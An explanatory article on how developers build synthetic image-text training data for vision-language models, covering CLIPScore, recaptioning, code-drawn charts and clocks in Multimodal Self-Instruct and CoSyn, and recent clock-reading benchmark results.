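# Making Image–Text Training Data from Models' Own Knowledge: Code-Drawn Images, Paired Generators and the Risk of Collapse

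## Making image–text training data from what models already know

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can take a photograph of a street and answer a question about how many bicycles are in it. Training a VLM requires a very large number of images paired with text, either captions or questions with their answers. For years, those pairs came from web pages and paid annotators. Developers now also make them from the knowledge in existing models, so no photographer or annotator works on the individual examples. Training examples produced by a model or a program are called synthetic data.

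### How a VLM is built and trained

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A connector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format a language model uses for words. A large language model (LLM) then takes the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself, the LLM reads and writes only text, including program code. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image or a text.

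*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, which resizes an image until both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each square. The connector merges the vectors from each two-by-two block of squares into one and projects it into the LLM's embedding space. An image of 448 by 448 pixels therefore gives 1,024 squares and, after merging, 256 visual tokens, which the LLM processes in the same sequence as the words of the question. The model is trained to predict only the text, not the visual tokens.

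Some recent models, such as Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, have no visual encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight to the language model (*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, 2026). *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) hypothesizes that the early layers of these two models relearn what an encoder does. These designs do not reduce the demand for image–text pairs. Shapourian and colleagues point out that training on images and text together from early on takes substantially more vision-text data.

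The usual order of training goes back to LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues built from an existing image encoder and an existing LLM in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They connected the two with a single matrix W, which converted the encoder's output Z into visual tokens H = W·Z. In the first stage, they froze the encoder and the LLM and trained only W, on 595,000 images with captions. In the second, they trained W and the LLM together on 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning about images.

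The first of these stages is pre-training, which teaches a VLM to connect images with text. The second is instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer questions and carry out requests. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) describes the same progression in all the VLMs it examines, though the models differ in which parts are updated. For instance, InternVL2-8B's second stage retrains the encoder, connector and LLM together. Pre-training mostly uses captions and instruction tuning mostly uses questions with answers. Developers make synthetic versions of both.

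### CLIP and CLIPScore

The image encoder often comes from CLIP, an older model, or one of its successors. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

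CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a single vector. It measures how well an image and a caption match by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In each training step, the model takes a batch of N image–caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, giving N × N values. For image i, with vector vᵢ, it gives caption j, with vector cⱼ, a probability proportional to exp(s · cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)), where s is a learned scale. The loss falls as the probability of the true caption rises, and the same calculation is done for each caption over all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

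This kind of training produces a shared embedding space, in which a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have embeddings close to each other. They are close only in relative terms, because a systematic offset called the modality gap still separates image embeddings from text embeddings.

Because the space is shared, CLIP can grade captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score of a caption with embedding c for an image with embedding v as

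CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because the observed cosines ran only from about 0 to 0.4, and this stretches them to a range of 0 to 1. On one set of expert ratings of photo captions, its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. The best earlier metric reached 50.1 using human-written captions for comparison, which CLIPScore does not need. When one noun in a correct caption was swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher 87 per cent of the time. It did worse on news captions, where the right words depend on knowledge from outside the picture.

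For synthetic data, CLIPScore's blind spots matter more than its average accuracy. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews evidence that CLIP-style models are unreliable on negation and counting. They also score barely above chance on Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order and each fits only one of two images. Part of the problem is that these models compress each caption into one vector, and *BindCLIP* (2026) explains that this compression may not preserve which attribute belongs to which object. A high CLIPScore is therefore decent evidence that a caption and an image concern the same things, but it can't reliably confirm that a bar chart has seven bars rather than eight.

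### Why matched pairs are scarce

The web has plenty of images, and many come with alt-text, the short description that a page's author attaches to a picture. Much of this text is useless for training. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists text that does not match its image, boilerplate, spam and duplicates among the problems. Radford and colleagues found that many photographs in a public set of 100 million had camera file names for titles. Keeping only the photographs with titles or descriptions in natural English left 15 million.

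The standard remedy is to filter the pairs. The LAION collections, the larger of which holds 5.85 billion pairs, include an image and its text only if their CLIP similarity score is high enough. *WAON* (2025) describes the same procedure, using a newer model instead of CLIP, for a Japanese collection of 155 million pairs. Filtering removes bad pairs, but it cannot add detail to captions that lack it.

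Charts, maps and diagrams present a different difficulty. A useful training example for these abstract images, which are built from lines, shapes and text, needs a question whose answer depends on reading the picture exactly. Web pages rarely supply such questions, so someone has to read off the values, write a question and work out the answer. *Multimodal Self-Instruct* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this labour-intensive and time-consuming. The survey *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) more generally describes text that refers to particular chart values, table cells or screen elements as costly to build and verify, and unevenly available across domains.

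A developer who is short of image–text pairs can collect more, with the problems just described, or keep real images and have a VLM write new captions for them, which is called recaptioning. Recaptioning takes little compute. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) recaptioned a corpus of about 100 million images using the equivalent of roughly 1,500 hours on a single high-end chip.

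The weakness of recaptioning is that the captioner can hallucinate, describing things the image does not show. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, split captions into single claims and had two VLMs check each claim against its image. In Recap-DataComp, an earlier recaptioned collection, 18 to 22 per cent of the claims lacked support, depending on which model judged. In new captions they generated for the same images, the share was 3.5 to 8 per cent. These figures are approximate, because the judges were compared with people on only 43 claims, from a different collection, and agreed with them about 84 to 85 per cent of the time. The high rate in Recap-DataComp is probably real, though, since Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model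 Pre-training*, used another judge and found 25 per cent of its details hallucinated. They also pre-trained a VLM on 20 million Recap-DataComp pairs. It averaged 52.1 over 15 tasks, slightly below the 53.1 of a model trained on ordinary alt-text for different images.

Recaptioning still needs a real image for every example. The remaining option is to make both halves of the pair.

### Three routes to a pair without a photograph

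An LLM can write a program that draws a picture, called a code-drawn image. In an example from Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, the LLM chooses to draw a clock face, sets the time to 8:10 and writes the plotting code. It then adds questions and answers, such as what the clock will show after eight hours of work (4:10). The answer follows from the time set in the program, so nobody has to read it off the image. The method suits abstract images because a few lines of code specify them completely, but it does not suit natural scenes such as a cow in a field.

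For the cow, a text-to-image model, which produces an image from a written description, can replace the program. In *Synth²*, Sharifzadeh, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024) picked object names at random from a long list and asked an LLM for a factual caption of 30 to 40 words containing each one. An image generator then illustrated the captions, one of which describes dairy cattle grazing with trees behind them. Because the caption comes first, the pair is accurate only if the generator follows it. Zhang and colleagues rejected this method for charts because, they argue, most text-to-image models cannot control fine detail. Small errors matter more in charts, since a bar drawn at 37 instead of 40 makes the answer wrong, while most captions would still be true of a cow of the wrong breed.

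Training data can also be made without drawing images. An LLM writes a caption, such as "a red bicycle leaning against a wall", and CLIP's text encoder turns it into an embedding. Because CLIP maps text and images into a shared space, that embedding lies in roughly the same direction as the embedding of a matching photograph, and the VLM can train on it as though it had come from an image. At test time, the embedding of a real photograph takes its place. This avoids rendering and storing pictures, but the modality gap is an obvious objection. The simplest version also loses detail because it represents the whole scene with one vector, while an ordinary VLM would use a few hundred visual tokens.

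*Synth²* somewhat resembles the text-embedding route, because its VLM can train on image embeddings without turning them into pixels. But an image generator produces those embeddings, whereas the text-embedding route uses no image generator.

### What the generators learned from

An LLM working only from text, rather than a VLM, often writes this training data. In the clock example, the LLM worked from its own idea, data and code, and an existing VLM only screened the finished images for legibility and layout. LLaVA's instruction data is an even clearer case, although its pictures were real photographs. Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 human-written captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects, but not the pictures, and asked for conversations in the tone of someone looking at the picture.

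This distinction affects which errors to expect. A VLM that recaptions a photograph can misread it. When an LLM invents a clock and draws it with code, there is no existing image to misread, but the LLM can put the hour hand in the wrong place or make an arithmetic mistake in the answer.

"Unimodal" is also a misleading term. A unimodal generator outputs only text or only images, but its training data may include both. A text-to-image model, for example, learns to draw from captioned images. The generator in *Synth²* had trained on 10.1 million image–text pairs from the web, and many public generators have trained on far more. Sharifzadeh and colleagues note that with an off-the-shelf generator, a VLM may simply learn what was in the generator's own training pairs, and training on those pairs directly might have worked as well. To rule this out, they pre-trained the generator and the VLM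 on the same dataset.

The text-embedding route also depends on paired data, because CLIP's shared space was trained on 400 million image–text pairs. Code-drawn images do not, at least in principle, because a plotting library turns a program into pixels by fixed rules, and no step requires a model that has learned which words go with which pictures. The other two routes use paired data to train the generator or the encoder. How much a VLM can gain from that indirect use of the pairs, beyond what it would learn from the pairs themselves, is an empirical question. Repeating the process also risks model collapse, in which models degrade as each generation trains on the output of the last. Sharifzadeh and colleagues mixed real pairs into their synthetic ones as a precaution.

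## Drawing abstract images with code

An LLM that has never processed a picture of a clock face can still write a program that draws one, because a lot of text describes how things look. Encyclopedias describe clocks, geometry lessons explain angles, and public code repositories contain programs that draw dials, charts and diagrams. Researchers can test how much of this an LLM has learned by asking it for a drawing program, running the program and checking the picture.

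### What text teaches about pictures

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, ran this test on two versions of GPT-3.5 and a text-only version of GPT-4. They asked for drawings at three levels of difficulty: arrangements of simple shapes, 1,000 common objects, and 1,000 scenes from the captions of a photograph collection. The LLMs used four drawing tools, including Matplotlib, a Python charting library, and TikZ, which draws figures in typeset documents. The researchers chose code because LLMs were poor at writing out pixel values and had already trained on code.

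To grade a drawing, they had CLIP compare it with every caption at the same level and recorded how high the right caption ranked. These ranks agreed well with people's judgements (correlation 0.82). But CLIP is weak on counting and arrangement, so a drawing can score well with some of its parts in the wrong place.

The LLMs handled some odd requests, including a birthday cake in the shape of a car. They drew shapes best, objects less well and scenes worst, and many drawings were coarse or left out part of the request. They had particular trouble with drawing digits and arranging several shapes as specified. Clocks and charts need both, but LLMs can still produce training data for them because a plotting library handles most of the drawing and arranging. For a bar chart, the LLM only has to give the library a list of values and labels, and the library calculates the bar heights and prints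 the numerals. Drawing a frog from circles and lines is much harder because the LLM has to choose every coordinate.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether LLMs could recognise a drawing from its code. They asked people to sketch objects and scenes in a program that recorded each step as code, then gave the LLMs the code and five possible labels. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4 scored 23.4 per cent on objects and 21.2 per cent on scenes, and the best result by any model was GPT-3.5's 38 per cent on scenes. An LLM can therefore draw something well and still fail to recognise it in someone else's code. This is a reason, when making synthetic data, to have the LLM base its questions on values it has already stated, such as a time of 8:10, rather than on its interpretation of the drawing commands.

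The drawings improved when the researchers repeatedly told a model that its code did not accurately represent the subject and asked it to do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings came close to GPT-4's. Picking the best of several separate attempts gave worse results, so the improvement did not come only from more tries. The model received no image and no specific criticism, so its first drawing must have left out some of its knowledge of the subject.

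The researchers then trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the drawings. They blended random groups of six from a set of 80,000 to make 1.3 million images. The network learned, without captions or labels, to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images. The researchers then froze the network and trained a single layer on top to sort real photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test. It got 36.2 per cent right. With the same procedure, an untrained network got 4.4 per cent, one trained on computer-generated fractals got 23.9 per cent, and one trained on real photographs of places got 55.6 per cent.

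The LLMs' drawings mostly lacked texture, so Sharma and colleagues mixed them with images from Shaders-21k, a collection of human-written graphics programs. The mixture reached 46.0 per cent, the best result without real photographs, but Shaders-21k alone reached 44.8. On a second test, which looked up the most similar photographs, the mixture led by only 0.1 points. So the drawings contain visual information that carries over to photographs, but they add little to a good set of texture programs. Leaving out GPT-4's drawings lowered the mixture's score on the first test by just 0.2 points. The result therefore depends little on GPT-4, whose knowledge may not have come from text alone, since one version of it accepted images.

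A more controlled approach is to train LLMs on known text and compare them. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained 16 LLMs of 3 billion parameters, each on text from a single kind of source, such as code, law or food writing. It then turned each LLM into a VLM with the same image encoder and image data, so any systematic difference came from the text. On tests that included counting, spatial relations and 3D layout, the best VLMs came from LLMs trained on reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food.

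In further experiments, Han and colleagues varied the share of text that involved reasoning in code, mathematics or science. Visual performance rose until that share reached about 75 per cent. Descriptions of objects, colours and positions also helped, but a small amount gave most of the benefit. The best blend they tried had about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description. It averaged 32.7 per cent on the visual tests, compared with 30.7 per cent for the worst blend in the same search, so the exact proportions don't matter much.

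Han and colleagues conclude that text mainly teaches a model to reason about what is in an image, while the ability to perceive details depends more on the image encoder and on instruction tuning. The gains in reasoning appeared with all three encoders they tried, but the results on perception varied by encoder. Removing perception examples from the instruction data lowered scores most on general questions about images and on charts and printed text. They acknowledge that the division is rough. Across 105 models, the correlation was only 0.37 between scores on the two kinds of perception test and 0.33 between scores on the two kinds of reasoning test.

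Even a rough division between reading a chart and reasoning about it gives a reason to expect code-drawn images to help. An LLM can already reason from a chart's values. A VLM built on that LLM mostly needs practice reading those values from the picture, and a program can draw as many pictures with known values as a developer wants.

However, *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) argues that plain text cannot fully capture the information in figures, typeset equations and page layouts. In its experiments, models trained directly on images of documents consistently outperformed models trained on the text of the same documents. An LLM that learned about diagrams only from extracted text probably lacks some of this visual information, which could limit the range of layouts in the diagrams it draws.

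### From a visual idea to a question and answer

Text-to-image models can draw more realistic clocks than plotting libraries can, but their clocks often show the wrong time. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) tested four open image generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Flux.1. Human annotators checked a sample of 40 of their clocks and found none with both hands within 6 degrees of the requested position. The average error, measured with automatic clock readers, was about 90 degrees, the same as would be expected if the hands pointed in random directions.

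The researchers largely fixed this in Stable Diffusion 2.1 by adding special inputs for the angles of the hands and training on 10,406 clock pictures. Human annotators then judged 75 per cent of its clocks correct. Ordinary fine-tuning with text prompts left accuracy below 1 per cent. The training pictures were restyled versions of clocks that a program had drawn, so the correct angles still came from code.

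The four original generators often drew a common clock position instead of the requested time. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) examines one such bias, towards 10:10, which prompts reduce but do not remove. A training set built from such images would contain many clocks labelled with the wrong time.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in Multimodal Self-Instruct by having a program set the clock's hands. GPT-4 Turbo does all the writing, from text alone. It begins with a visual idea, which is a short description of an image that code can draw, such as a clock with an hour hand and a minute hand. For charts, they started from a few keywords, such as GDP, energy consumption and employment rate, and had the LLM expand them into a large library. Each chart's topic is drawn at random from this library, which stops the LLM from returning to the same few subjects.

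The LLM next makes up the data. For the clock, it chooses a time of 8:10, a round shape, the colour black and a size. For a pie chart, it would choose a percentage for each slice. The data doesn't have to be real to teach a VLM to read charts, as long as the picture matches it.

In the third step, the LLM writes the plotting code, usually for Matplotlib or for ECharts, another charting library. Zhang and colleagues tell the LLM to define details such as colours, font sizes and the position of the legend explicitly, because the questions will later use these details.

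For a clock, the program also has to turn the time into angles. Measured clockwise from 12, they are

minute hand = 6 × m degrees,
hour hand = 30 × h + 0.5 × m degrees,

where h is the hour and m the number of minutes past it. At 8:10, the minute hand is at 60 degrees and the hour hand at 245, slightly past the 8. If the LLM left out the last term, the hour hand would point exactly at the 8, an error of 5 degrees that few people would notice. At 8:50, the same mistake would put the hour hand 25 degrees out, and the clock would look like 7:50. The program would run without complaint, and the VLM would learn to read the clock an hour wrong.

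In the last step, the LLM receives the idea, the data and the code together and writes questions with answers. It also writes a rationale for each answer, a short explanation of how to reach it. The clock has three questions:

- What time does the dial show? (8:10)
- If it showed this time when someone left home, what time is it after eight hours of work? (4:10 or 16:10)
- If it shows this time after an hour and a half of exercise, which number did the hour hand point to at the start? (6 or 7, because the time was 6:40)

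In the rationale for the second question, the LLM first states that the clock shows 8:10, as if it had looked at the clock, and then adds eight hours. The LLM took the time from the data, but a VLM that trains on the rationale has to read it from the picture.

Two leading VLMs of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, misread this clock on all three questions. Asked for the time, GPT-4V answered 10:10 and Gemini answered 2:42. On the second question, GPT-4V read the clock as 11:10 and added eight hours to get 7:10, while Gemini read it as 1:50 and got 9:50. On the third, they read 1:30 and 2:30, and correctly subtracted an hour and a half from each. Each model gave three different readings of the same clock but made no arithmetic errors, as Han and colleagues' division between reasoning and perception would predict. GPT-4V's first answer was also the time that image generators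 tend to draw, although a single example can't show that the two errors have the same cause.

A question can be flawed even when its answer is taken from the data. One example in Zhang and colleagues' prompts is an organisation chart for a "Digital Forensics Unit" with two departments, each with two subdivisions. The question is how many nodes there are in the unit, and the answer given is 2, which counts only the departments. Someone looking at the chart could reasonably answer 6, or 7 with the unit itself. The data is right and the picture presumably matches it, but a VLM could be marked wrong for reading the chart correctly.

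Road maps need an extra step to ensure that a route connects the start to the destination. Zhang and colleagues based this step on rapidly exploring random trees, a method from robot path planning. The LLM chooses the size of the map and the settings for a random walk: its directions, their probabilities and the maximum number of steps. Its program then walks at random from a starting point into unexplored parts of the map until the steps run out. The end of the walk becomes the destination, so a route always exists. The map shows obstacles in one colour and open ground in another, with markers such as "t2" and "5K" along the way. The question is to find a path, and the answer lists the walk's moves from marker to marker. Most of the maps require at least two intersections and turns.

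Three filters then remove bad examples. If the code fails to run, the LLM gets the error message and tries again, and after three failed retries the pipeline drops the idea. LLaVA-1.5, a VLM, checks that each picture has a sensible layout, legible text and no overlapping elements. Finally, the LLM answers each question several times using the idea and the code, and the most common answer becomes the label. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not one that the LLM makes every time.

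Four graduate students rated a random tenth of the test questions on scales from 1 to 5. These filters raised the average rating for image quality from 2.4 to 4.0 and for answer accuracy from 3.5 to 4.3. Some answers may still be wrong, and no filter checks an answer against the finished picture. LLaVA-1.5 would have been a poor choice for that check, since its 7-billion-parameter version scored only 10.5 per cent on the charts in the resulting test.

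### What LLaVA learned from the drawings

Zhang and colleagues used the pipeline to make both a test and a training set. The test has 3,658 images with 11,193 questions and covers charts, tables, road maps, flowcharts, relation graphs, layouts such as floor plans, visual puzzles, and dashboards (dials and gauges, including clocks, speedometers and thermometers). Road maps account for 3,000 of the images, while the 1,013 dashboard questions concern just 73 images and the 252 layout questions just 25.

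Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average of the VLMs, 64.7 per cent, followed by GPT-4o with 60.0. The paper's text swaps these two averages, but its scores for the eight tasks confirm this order. Two undergraduates averaged 82.1 per cent. The gap was widest on tasks that people find easy, such as dashboards, where the students scored 85.3 per cent and the best VLM, GPT-4o, scored 54.8. On visual puzzles, the students scored only 62.5 per cent, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so either the puzzles were hard for everyone or some of the reference answers were wrong.

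The training set has 62,476 questions on three of the eight kinds of image. There are 34,590 about charts, 10,886 about tables and 17,000 about road maps. Every road map has one question, but the chart and table questions share only 2,338 images, or about 19 questions per image. The researchers used this set to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, an improved version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a method called LoRA, and went through the data once, which took about four hours. They also trained versions on parts of the data to see whether one kind of image helped with another. Zhang and colleagues report these scores, in per cent, on the charts, tables and road maps of their own test:

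| Training data | Charts | Tables | Road maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 10.5 | 15.8 | 0.3 |
| Charts only | 29.8 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Tables only | 17.3 | 47.8 | 6.0 |
| Road maps only | 9.8 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Charts and tables | 31.0 | 50.4 | 7.6 |
| All three | 30.3 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Trained on all three kinds of data, the small model beat every commercial VLM in the comparison on road maps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.2 per cent, GPT-4o 37.8 and the students 75.0. The score is the share of landmarks that the model names in the right order, not the share of maps solved, so a failed route can earn most of the marks. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 0.8 out of 1 for a route that the researchers mark as wrong.

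Training on charts alone raised the road-map score from 0.3 to 8.9 per cent, and training on tables alone raised it to 6.0. Training on road maps did not help with charts or tables. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tasks may need different capabilities. They call the effect of map training on the other tasks insignificant, although the table score fell by about a third, from 15.8 to 10.3. A simpler explanation for part of the gain on maps is that the original model scored almost zero, so any training that got it to read labels and list them in order would help it get some landmarks right, even if it had learned nothing about finding a route.

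The gains were much smaller on tests made outside the pipeline. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 19.9 to 23.9 per cent on ChartQA, an established test of chart reading, and from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. Reading the pipeline's own charts takes much the same skill as reading ChartQA's, but the score on them rose by 19.8 points, compared with 4 on ChartQA. This is most likely because the same LLM chose the topics and wrote the code for both the pipeline's training images and its test images, using the same libraries and types of question. A model can learn those regularities, and the expected form of an answer, without getting much better at reading charts in general.

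Results on the pipeline's five other kinds of image were similar. The fine-tuned model had not trained on any of them, and it gained about 2 points on average. Most of that gain came from layouts, where its score rose from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent, but that is only about 16 more right answers on 252 questions. Its score rose by 2.7 points on flowcharts and hardly changed on relation graphs and visual puzzles. On dashboards, which show clocks and gauges, it stayed at 16.5 per cent despite training on tens of thousands of questions about charts, tables and maps.

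These results don't rule out that code-drawn images can teach a general skill. Chart accuracy was still rising as the researchers increased the training questions from 35,000 to 62,000. LLaVA-1.5 was also a weak base model. Zhang and colleagues point out that most VLMs of the time shrank every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which destroys fine lines, and relied on CLIP-based encoders, which capture an image's subject better than its geometry. The training set was also small and covered few types of images. CoSyn, a later project, used the same approach with a much larger and more varied set of images.

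### Reading clocks and other images in 2026

VLMs have improved a great deal since those tests. The improvement is clearest for clocks, because Alek Safar launched a dedicated test, ClockBench, in September 2025. It contains 180 clock faces. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, each comes with four types of question: reading the time, calculating with it, turning a hand by a given angle and converting the time to another time zone. At launch, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3 per cent of the clocks correctly, while people read 89.1 per cent correctly.

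Qwen3-VL, an open-weight Chinese model, leads a later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* with 39.4 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top score at 50.1 per cent. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7 per cent by mid-September 2026, compared with 90.7 per cent for humans. Within a year, the best VLM has therefore gone from reading about one clock in seven correctly to two in three, but it still misreads clocks far more often than people do.

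Scores on different clock tests are not comparable. The Decoder compared the 2025 ClockBench score of 13.3 per cent with GPT-4o's 54.8 per cent on Zhang and colleagues' dashboards and took the gap as a sign that ClockBench is much harder. GPT-4o itself scored only 5 per cent on ClockBench, which is a more direct comparison because the model is the same. Part of the difference comes from the marking. Zhang and colleagues accept a number within 5 per cent of the right one, and their dashboards include thermometers and speedometers. ClockBench requires a model to decide whether the clock shows a possible time and then report every part of it, including the seconds and the date if the face has them.

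One cause of the errors is that the hour hand usually stops well inside the ring of numerals, so the model has to extend its line outwards to tell where it points. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that VLMs read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels around the dial, but that accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short. The same weakness would affect any gauge with a short needle.

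Unfamiliar times may be another cause. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock-reading network to check its generated clocks. When the requested times fell on quarter-hours, the three models judged between 63 and 78 per cent of the clocks correct. At other times, the specialised network still accepted 78 per cent, but GPT-5.6 accepted only 51 per cent and Claude Opus 5 only 47. The specialised network's unchanged rate suggests that the clocks were no worse at these times and that the two VLMs misread times such as 4:37 more often than times such as 4:30.

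Illingworth thinks models improved on ClockBench because anyone can generate as many labelled clocks as they like. Such data does exist, since the clock pictures used to improve the image generator came from a public dataset of a million program-drawn clocks. But this explanation is a conjecture about how companies trained their models. Larger models, better encoders and higher resolution could also explain the rise.

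Models differ widely even on very simple shapes. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave four companies' VLMs the kind of chart opticians use and asked which way each of 61 symbols pointed. In their fast modes, GPT was right 97.0 per cent of the time, Claude 76.3, Grok 64.1 and Gemini 43.0. With longer reasoning, Grok rose to 96.6 per cent and Gemini to 64.4, but GPT fell slightly, to 93.3. Prompt wording mattered just as much. Through its programming interface, Claude scored 98.6 per cent with the full prompt and 50.1 per cent with a shortened one. A single score for how well a VLM reads diagrams can therefore be misleading.

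Scientific images also remain difficult, even for models with tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks, three times each, and let them run code and use image-inspection tools. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, answering 64 per cent of the tasks correctly in all three runs. More inspection did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 60 and 59 per cent, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

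Route-finding on maps appears to have no recent leaderboard comparable to ClockBench. A related test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, has AI agents draw a map rather than read one. Each agent gets about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and has to produce a floor plan with the right rooms, connections and relative sizes. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect plans score 1, Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human baseline at 0.586, though neither does the task very accurately.

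## Code-drawn charts, documents and screens at scale

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on 2,338 charts and tables. Running their pipeline for longer would produce more images, but an LLM given the same request thousands of times tends to repeat topics and layouts. Developers who want hundreds of thousands of images put much of their design work into preventing this repetition. They also can't inspect every image, so they have to accept some bad ones.

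### CoSyn's sources of variety

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, built CoSyn, which takes a short description of a domain, such as "book covers", and produces a training set for it. They write the process as

P(I, T | q) = P_LM(C | q) × P(I | C) × P_LM(T | C),

where q is the description, C the code, I the image and T the questions and answers. An LLM handles the first and last factors, and ordinary rendering software handles the middle one. As in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, the LLM writes the questions without the picture, so it can ask about something the picture fails to show, such as a label that ran off the page.

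To vary the topics, CoSyn draws on a public list of 200,000 personas, each a one-sentence description of a person. For a book cover, it might pick a science-fiction novelist who likes alien worlds, and the LLM then proposes a novel about extraterrestrial plants and animals. Next, the LLM writes the contents. The prompt for documents requires realistic material with real-world names and no placeholders, all on one page. Another prompt requires code with distinctive fonts, colours and layout. Finally, an LLM writes five to ten questions, each with an explanation and a short answer. Most ask for a single fact in the document, and some require combining several.

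The descriptions and the drawing tools add more variety. Yang and colleagues used over 500 descriptions, including 51 kinds of chart and 107 kinds of document, from receipts to meeting minutes. CoSyn's 11 rendering tools include Matplotlib and other charting libraries, HTML for web pages and documents, LaTeX for mathematics and circuits, LilyPond for sheet music, and RDKit for chemical structures. The resulting dataset, CoSyn-400K, has 400,000 images and 2.7 million training rows, nearly seven per image. It cost about $8,000, or two cents an image.

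Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the data and the code, and GPT-4o mini wrote the questions. Yang and colleagues call these models text-only LLMs, but both also accept images, so some of their knowledge may come from pictures, as with GPT-4.

To measure variety, the researchers used CLIP to embed 10,000 random images from each dataset, then averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs. CoSyn's charts scored 0.596 and ChartQA's scored 0.340. FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA, three older collections of program-drawn charts, scored between 0.268 and 0.420.

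Using several drawing tools helped only a little. A VLM trained on 45,000 charts from Matplotlib alone scored 73.9 per cent on ChartQA, and one trained on 45,000 charts from several tools scored 75.2. The choice of LLM mattered more. A VLM trained on 100,000 charts scored 77.2 per cent when the charts came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.4 when they came from GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's code failed more often, particularly in less common languages and libraries.

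### Results on seven benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested the data on a VLM made from a CLIP encoder and Mistral-7B, an LLM with 7 billion parameters. They pre-trained it on real images with detailed captions, so CoSyn supplied only instruction-tuning data. For that stage, they combined three sources:

- 138,000 training images from five of the benchmarks themselves;
- about 1 million images from 12 other academic datasets;
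- CoSyn's 400,000 images.

All seven benchmarks use images that contain text. The table shows the scores on five of them and the average over all seven, in per cent. DocVQA uses documents, TableVQA uses tables, AI2D uses school science diagrams, and TextVQA uses photographs that contain writing.

| Training data | ChartQA | DocVQA | TableVQA | AI2D | TextVQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
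| Academic | 60.7 | 56.2 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| CoSyn | 79.4 | 80.5 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 70.5 |
| Academic and CoSyn | 80.8 | 82.9 | 64.9 | 83.9 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Benchmarks' own | 77.4 | 87.4 | 51.8 | 91.3 | 81.1 | 75.9 |
| Benchmarks' own and academic | 81.4 | 87.9 | 53.6 | 91.6 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| All three | 86.3 | 90.0 | 65.8 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 80.9 |

With all three sources, the model averaged 80.9, beating the best open competitor of similar size, Llama 3.2 11B (77.0), and two commercial models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash (76.2) and GPT-4V (72.8). This score uses whichever answering style did better on each benchmark, a short answer or reasoning followed by an answer, which raises the average slightly. With short answers throughout, the average would be 80.3, still the highest.

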